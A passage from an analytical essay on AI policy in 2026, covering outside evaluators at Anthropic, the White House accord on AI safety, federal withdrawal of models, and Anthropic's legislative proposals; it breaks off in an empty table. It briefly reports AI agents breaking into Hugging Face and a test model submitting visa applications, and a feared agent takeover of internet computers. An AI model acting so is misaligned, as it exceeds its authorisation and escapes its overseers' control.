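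Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version changed the reviewers' minds on one important matter, leading them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival or an attorney general who read only the public report would have formed too favorable a view. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

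### Evaluators with more access and whistleblowers

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Their job would include verifying that the company kept its safety commitments and reporting incidents. METR has since had much more access, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

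Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence. Even a regulator that read this evidence in confidence might be unable to settle a case, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

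Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove supervisors because it dislikes their questions.

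Voluntary outside review can detect some problems. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing records for METR, and METR published serious criticism of the company's risk report. But such review is a weak basis for enforcement, because a developer planning to break a promise could withdraw the evaluators' access first. Rivals would at least notice that the evaluators had left, and might guess why.

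A whistleblower can provide evidence that the company never agreed to share. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's safety staff would know which safeguards existed and how they had understood the ambiguous sentence before the model was ready. If they had always read it as the Midas Project did, their messages would be damaging evidence against OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI sent him very little. An insider could tell his office which documents exist so that it could demand them by name.

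No whistleblower is publicly known to have provided the main evidence in any of the three cases. Bonta said his figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. SB 53's protections should encourage safety employees to come forward, but they probably don't cover a METR evaluator working inside a developer. That evaluator could see the company break a promise and still need its permission to publish the evidence.

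## The White House accord of 2026 and federal power without a fixed rule

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, promising him that they would have outsiders assess their safety controls. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

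Like the commitments of 2023, the accord is a mutual pledge with the government as witness, but when companies signed the accord, the government had recently shown that it could stop a release. In June the Trump administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models and had pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of a new one. The accord does not threaten such measures against a company that breaks it, but the signatories knew the government could take them.

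### Four layers of control

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the short text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
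- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve.

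Some of the accord's terms go further than the law. The accord covers models in training, such as the experimental agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also commits OpenAI to using an outside auditor, whereas OpenAI's legal framework for California and the European Union provides only that the company "may" seek outside input. However, the accord, unlike the law, carries no fixed penalty.

The board committee could matter most when managers ignore their own staff, because an internal team that can report only to those managers can't do much about it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

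The accord sets no minimum standard for the controls and contains no promise to hold back a dangerous model. The auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed a filter to catch only half of dangerous requests, and it did, an auditor could give the company a clean report. Audits of the chemical industry's management systems had the same weakness.

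Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also leaves open who may conduct an audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules for auditors. Her criticism is still fair, and the signatories could address much of it without a law by agreeing at their standards meetings on minimum qualifications and on what an audit must cover.

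The six companies already had several of the practices in place, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements predicts this kind of pledge, which requires little new effort, when companies think a law is unlikely.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A court cannot enforce a moral obligation, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The text sets no penalty, appoints no government inspector and gives a signatory no way to complain about a rival.

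Many players in Ostrom's experiments kept promises that nobody enforced. A Newsweek commentary, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), was therefore too hasty in objecting that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with American boardrooms. But Ostrom's players could see after every round how much the group had taken from the pool, while AI developers cannot see whether a rival's controls work.

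If a company falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, federal deception law or SB 53 might apply. A company could also write the four layers into its California framework, and would then risk a penalty for not following them. A signatory that left the layers out of its framework and later dropped one openly would probably violate neither law.

Supporters of the accord disagreed from the start about its purpose. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu reads this as declaring the job done. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

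Both readings have some basis in the text. The signatories say that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which fits Sacks's view and leaves no company answerable for another. They add that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which gives some support to Amodei's reading. They also commit to the steps whether or not a law ever requires them. This ties the pledges less closely to legislation than in 2023, when the companies intended their promises to last until regulation replaced them.

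If Congress adopts Sacks's reading, it will treat the accord as a reason not to legislate, and the pledge will lose its best chance of a fixed penalty. The public seemed unlikely to consider the matter settled. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll less than two weeks earlier, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

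### Dates for auditors and committees

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and a federal task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column of the table below covers what a competitor could find out.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Whether a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
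| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, without the company's help |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
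| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only if the company reports it |

Dates help a mutual pledge because a missed one is easy to recognize. If five companies have announced an auditor by New Year and a sixth has not, the five will know which company to question. However, no date governs when an auditor must finish, so a company could hire one in December and release several models before receiving any findings. The wording for the board committee is even weaker, since a company that only promised to "aim" for a meeting has not broken its promise if the meeting never takes place.

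By early December, no signatory appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord, and no shared standards from the promised meetings are publicly known. Anthropic had given METR's evaluators access, but under its own separate promise.

### From witness to supervisor

The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, has taken on work beyond the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead it. The commission can act against deceptive companies.

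The task force's first action, in October, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

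On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

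It is unclear what the task force would do to a company that ignored its directive. The events of June suggest that the government might not wait for a new law.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order instructs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities, according to Reddy in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must then design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies and give the government access up to 30 days before release.

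As written, the framework is much weaker than a license. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a phrase that NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes from it. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without authority from Congress, and courts would likely stop any attempt quickly.

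Under voluntary review, a company that hands over its model and waits 30 days may lose the lead to a rival that does not, which is the problem a backstop is supposed to solve. The benefits to the company are less clear. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the arrangement can work while developers are unsure of the trade-offs.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tested models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had cooperated since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes. Companies may accept a short delay to stay on good terms with the government, especially if they expect it to act against companies that refuse.

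### How Commerce took two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that does not know its users' nationalities can hardly obey such a ban without withdrawing the model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

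Those 19 days could easily have cost more than any state fine. A company that earned $50 billion a year, a quarter of it from the withdrawn models, would lose about $650 million in that time, or 650 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

The legal basis was doubtful. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that this theory fits chatbots poorly. Users have only potential access to answers that the model has not yet written, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

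The government's reasons for acting were also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". An Amazon report about a jailbreak apparently prompted the decision, which did not rest on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The article adds that the government's relationship with Anthropic was already so bad that outsiders could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the government disliked.

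Developers can help police a pledge by reporting flaws in one another's AI systems, which they have the skill to find. In one of Han and colleagues' models, safe developers restrain unsafe ones in this way. But without a published standard for judging the reports, a company could use one to delay a competitor. Nothing in the public accounts shows that Amazon had that aim.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. A company that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason to accept such a request, even if it thinks it would win in court. The government can therefore stop a release even when its legal authority is weak, and judges may get few chances to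 rule on that authority.

### A licensing system that nobody outside can read

By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner wrote that the government had not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the framework is "voluntary" in name only, and the administration reportedly finished the text in early August. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

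Secrecy matters for a mutual pledge because each developer wants to know what will happen to a rival that cuts corners on safety. If Google or xAI releases a powerful model, Anthropic may not know whether the government tested it, waived the test or never asked for one.

Unpredictable enforcement also weakens the incentive to be careful. In the two-developer example, the government had to block just over 40 percent of breaches to make keeping the pledge worthwhile. That assumed it never blocked a company that kept its word. Suppose it blocks such a company with probability a, and a company that breaks its word with probability b. If the rival keeps the pledge and goes unblocked, keeping it is worth 3(1 − a) and breaking it is worth 5(1 − b). Keeping it is then the better choice only if

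b > 0.4 + 0.6a.

The government has to stop more than 52 percent of breaches if it wrongly blocks one careful company in five, and more than 70 percent if it wrongly blocks half of them. If it blocks careful and careless companies equally often, it gives neither a reason to be careful, however often it acts. The withdrawal of Fable 5 may have been justified, but because the government stated no standard, other developers could not learn which precautions would have kept the model on the market.

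Suspicion of favoritism does a different kind of damage, because it can lead a developer to break the pledge even if its rival has no protection. In the assurance game, developer A keeps the pledge if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to keep it. Suppose A believes B would keep it 80 percent of the time if B feared the government, but never if officials were protecting B. If A sees a 40 percent chance that officials are protecting B, its confidence in B falls to 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8), and A breaks the pledge.

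American developers have grounds for such suspicions. The Straits Times reports from official records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's movement. There is no public evidence that either fact affected the government's decisions, and the government restricted OpenAI's model as well as Anthropic's. But a published rule would let rivals check whether the government had applied the same standard to each of them.

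Some in the industry seem to have reached a similar conclusion. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June the administration's plans for vetting models had left some companies yearning for Biden-style regulation. These companies had bet heavily on Trump's initial hands-off approach.

### The case for discretion

Speed is the best argument for letting officials decide case by case. The Commerce Department got two frontier models off the market almost immediately, whereas California took months just to file its suit against OpenAI. None of the statutes and lawsuits described earlier is known to have stopped a model by early December.

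Officials can also respond to dangers that no legislature foresaw. A model that submitted visa applications would probably not count as a reportable incident under SB 53, but the task force could demand reports of such behavior as soon as it learned of one case. A company also cannot avoid its obligations by amending its own framework, as it can in California and New York, because the government controls the standard.

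Keeping the government's cybersecurity test secret has some advantages. If the test were public, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn from the questions. A developer that does not know the exact threshold may also stay further below it. But this works only if caution makes a block less likely, and officials have given companies little reason to believe that it does.

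A government could keep most of these advantages and still tell companies what to expect. It could keep the test questions secret but publish which models it covers, how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can appeal. It could also list every model it has reviewed, so that rivals would know none of them had skipped the process. Appeals would slow the process a little, but officials could keep the power to impose a short emergency halt while an appeal went ahead.

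The order of June 2026 provides part of what such a system would need. According to NYU Stern's analysis, a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold would help support a workable mandatory regime. Congress would probably have to supply the rest, because the administration lacks the authority to require developers to take part. A statute would not remove the danger of abuse. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, and prefers informal early access through the Commerce Department's existing testing center.

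Informal access gives officials less power to abuse, but it also lets a careless developer opt out. Published criteria would reduce the risk of abuse while keeping the power to block, and would make that power a better deterrent. If they cut the chance of wrongly blocking a careful company from 20 percent to 5 percent, the share of breaches the government must stop to make the pledge worth keeping would fall from 52 percent to 43 percent. The task force could recommend such criteria before its 120 days end in February.

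## Executives who ask for laws that bind their rivals

Some AI executives have asked Congress to pass laws that would restrain their own companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licenses for powerful AI systems in 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published three increasingly strict proposals in 2026. A company may want such a law so that it can keep expensive safeguards without losing ground to less careful competitors. It may also want one because the law would hurt its competitors more.

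### Sharing a burden or raising rivals' costs

In the two-developer example, a penalty that made both companies keep their pledge left both better off, and neither gained at the other's expense.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a less flattering motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by enough more. A standard model of two competing sellers shows how large the difference has to be. Suppose the price of an AI service is $10 minus the number of units sold, and each company decides how much to supply. If a company's cost per unit is x and its rival's is y, its profit is

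((10 − 2x + y)/3)².

When both companies have costs of $1, each earns $9. A rule that adds $1 to each company's cost cuts each one's profit to $7.11. A rule that adds 50 cents to the leader's cost and $2 to its rival's raises the leader's profit to $11.11 and cuts the rival's to $3.36. The leader gains only if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's cost as to its own.

Paperwork and audits can cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 4 percent if it is $500 million.

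The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that selfish and sincere supporters often want the same law. Baptists in the American South favored bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers favored them because the bans shut their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could then please the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. An AI executive could be both at once, truly afraid of the technology and well placed to profit from a rule against it, so it doesn't help much to ask whether the fear is real. Four other questions are easier to check:

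- Would the rule bind the company that proposes it?
- Would it cost that company more than its rivals?
- Does the company lobby for the same rule in private?
- Does it comply before the law makes it?

Early compliance is ambiguous evidence of good faith. A company that already has a safeguard pays nothing extra when the law requires it, so it gains from any cost the law imposes on rivals. Early compliance is stronger evidence when the safeguard is expensive and the law may never pass.

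### Altman's licenses and OpenAI's later positions

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a developer that did not meet its safety standards. He also called for independent audits and said the rules should not slow down startups or open-source projects.

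OpenAI had the best-known model at the time, so the licensing rule would have applied to it from the start. But a license can also protect whoever already holds one. OpenAI also soon lobbied against other regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as automatically high-risk. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should make such rules instead. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws, and in May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

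Altman asked for licenses when no bill to create them was close to passing, and OpenAI resisted the more concrete bills that followed. He may have changed his mind over those two years, and he had reasons to, including stronger Chinese competition. By June 2026, OpenAI was again saying that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

### Amodei's case for tests and a power to block

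In 2025, Anthropic asked mainly for disclosure laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that strict rules written earlier might have missed the real dangers. He had thought companies should first disclose their tests and accidents, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write better rules. He now considered the evidence sufficient, above all because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown about AI and cybersecurity.

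He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks, subject to protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could be a public agency or private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

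This was a large change for Anthropic, which in 2024 had asked California's legislature to limit the state's power under SB 1047 to act before harm occurred. Now it wanted a government to be able to stop a release because of a test result. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

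Skeptics had already suggested a business motive for Anthropic's warnings, since a product that sounds frightening can also sound valuable. The company had raised the alarm about self-improving AI earlier that month, just days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, as Scientific American noted. The timing is weak evidence of such a motive, because AI companies are nearly always raising money, and few investors would pay more for a product because its maker wants officials to be able to ban it.

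### The employees' letter and the September call to slow down

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. They also work for competing companies, so the letter is hard to explain as one company's plan to hurt another.

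Amodei took up their phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

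He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same.

The other steps need rivals or governments to act. Amodei openly made the argument from shared burdens, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

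Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and Parekh writes that Washington then called the idea a hoax. The endorsements committed nobody to a date or a speed. They were also a poor guide to who would sign the White House accord later that month, since Nvidia signed and Microsoft did not.

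### The draft bill that leaked in October

A more detailed record of what Anthropic wanted came out by accident. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates, normally Anthropic's allies, were among the draft's harshest critics.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the draft let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, meet SB 53's thresholds for damage and casualties, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department had to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

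The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, according to Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would also have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

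A judge who had just heard Commerce describe that harm would presumably consider it anyway. The word "imminent" seems a bigger obstacle. Suppose blocking a model would cost its developer and users $650 million, and the model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, about three times the cost of the block. But a lawyer for the developer could reasonably argue that damage with a 2 percent chance of happening isn't imminent.

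Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with Commerce and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But they could certify themselves as qualified, and Commerce could not set standards for them. A developer that disliked an evaluator's report could pay in full and hire another evaluator the following year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

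The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*), a standard that few of the draft's critics thought the draft met.

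### How it compared with the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Like Anthropic's proposal, the bill would require outside evaluators and, in exchange, override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Hashim finds the Anthropic draft weaker in what it offered in return. The FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing for evaluators. The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. Calvin thought this bar would probably make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's text, Commerce could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

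The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on companies' security, and with ways to handle models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. He still finds it inexcusable that Anthropic offered a weaker bill in October than two legislators had introduced in July, even though a summer of incidents had made stronger laws more likely.

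### Anthropic's defense of the draft

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He conceded the most on state law, saying Anthropic would rewrite that part to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

He compared the draft's provision for blocking models to how courts handle urgent chemical or workplace hazards. The power to halt a model was substantial, he wrote, and the law should guard against its abuse without setting the bar so high that nobody ever uses it. He was open to revisiting the damage thresholds, and added that the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. This last point seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account that no other agency could suspend a model, unless the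 draft treated those powers as separate.

Mowshowitz replied that a frontier model could do irreversible damage, so the government should be able to take it down first and argue afterward. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

Anthropic had a particular reason to distrust officials, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June, days after Amodei asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. That experience explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but not why evaluators should certify themselves or why Commerce should never be able to raise their standards. Amodei's June essay had called for the government to authorize and inspect evaluators.

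### The November principles

Amodei's next proposal, on 30 November, was considerably stricter than the leaked draft. Parekh summarizes the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A developer would assess risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using it internally, and not only before release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
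- Every company would have to host embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Regulators would block training or deployment at set levels of capability if safety and security had not kept up.

The table shows how the requests changed over six months.

| | June essay | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
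| What the government could stop | Release | Release or use | Release and internal training |
| Who would evaluate | A public agency, or private organizations that it authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that certify themselves | The government or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators |
| What would happen to state laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Congress would override several kinds of frontier AI law | Federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas |

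Amodei also wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage with approval. An executive looking for an easy way to limit legal risk would have asked for a law that shields compliant companies from lawsuits.

Amodei still rejects a complete halt. In the essay, he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also describes a way to influence rivals without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that attract engineers, but seems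 less likely to for a long delay that lets another company take the lead.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his company.

### Ninety days in law and fourteen days alone

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer waiting period on everyone than Anthropic will observe by itself. Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei wants the law to set the wait at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and to let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own wait, which he calls an experiment, is 14 days. During that time, the company will not use a model that advances the frontier to research how to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work.

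The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström, who thinks companies on a path to disaster should delay it unconditionally, was much harsher. He supposed that AI might escape human control after six more generations of Claude, in which case waiting 14 days per generation would delay that outcome by 84 days. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

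Anthropic can keep using its old model during a longer wait, so it would lose only the extra research that the new model would have made possible. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, Anthropic loses about 3 days of work at the old pace during a 14-day wait, and 18 days during a 90-day wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast, Anthropic loses the full 90 days during a 90-day wait.

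Anthropic has accepted a longer delay than the smaller of these figures. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So if he expected the next model to speed up research only modestly, Anthropic could tolerate waiting 90 days alone. His reluctance makes more sense if he expects a large speedup, which is also when waiting would do the most good.

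A law would have to specify which models have to wait. Suppose a leader finishes a model on day 0 and a rival finishes an equally capable one on day 60. If every model above a fixed level of capability has to wait 90 days, the leader can start using its model for research on day 90 and the rival on day 150, so the leader keeps its 60-day advantage. If only a model more capable than any existing one has to wait, the rival can start on day 60, a month before the leader. This second rule would delay the leader far more than its rivals, and might tempt developers to let someone else go first. Amodei's phrase, a model with "significantly greater capabilities", does not specify what lawmakers should compare the model with.

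### Amodei's December reply

The essays did not persuade Bullock. In early December he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had long been good at saying sensible things about legislation, but that people should now judge the company by its actions, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Amodei answered at length, and 凤凰网 published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

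He began with SB 1047. He had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and all of them hated it. So he wrote several alternative versions himself, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support for the amended bill. He recalled that one investor had made a mafia-style threat to get the company to oppose the bill outright.

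Amodei gave a similar account of SB 53. He wrote that Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, but that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large company neutral. Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He believes the company also played a key role in the Illinois law, which he calls the strongest in the country.

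He took responsibility for two mistakes in the leaked draft, saying Anthropic had packaged it to look like a complete bill and had made it override too much state law. He said he had not read it because it was never a major effort to pass a law. That may be true, but it weakens his claim that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public, because congressional staff had the draft whether or not he had read it. On both state law and evaluators, the draft was weaker than his June essay, and he did not address the difference on evaluators.

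His more interesting argument is that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never develop a rigorous procedure and can end up approving too much, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge tends to be stricter in practice. The Commerce Department's conduct in June partly supports his complaint about unlimited power. But a law could allow the short emergency halt suggested earlier and require the agency to defend it in court within, say, ten days.

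Amodei promised to support all five November principles, with federal law mainly as a floor, and to back state and federal bills or seek to amend them, depending on how well they fit those principles. Some readers objected to his being involved at all, and one asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing American laws.

### Campaign money on both sides

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group's main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman is the donor, not OpenAI, and his money has gone to a campaign against the kind of state laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

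In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic reported spending $720,000. Anthropic's single gift to Public First Action was about 28 times that amount.

A donation of this size is hard to dismiss as publicity, especially since it went to oppose an effort with at least five times as much money. But it does not prove that Anthropic wants strict rules. A company could sincerely prefer some federal law to none and still try to shape the details to suit itself, as the leaked draft suggests.

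### Whether the proposals amount to regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulated company shapes the rules for its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought was damaging startups. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called the November plan regulatory capture. Amodei replied that in 2024 he had read up on the economics of capture and found that it was real in some industries, but that it made little sense the way critics applied it to AI.

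The four tests give a mixed answer:

| Proposal | Binds the proposer | Costs the proposer more than rivals | Same request in private | Compliance before any law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
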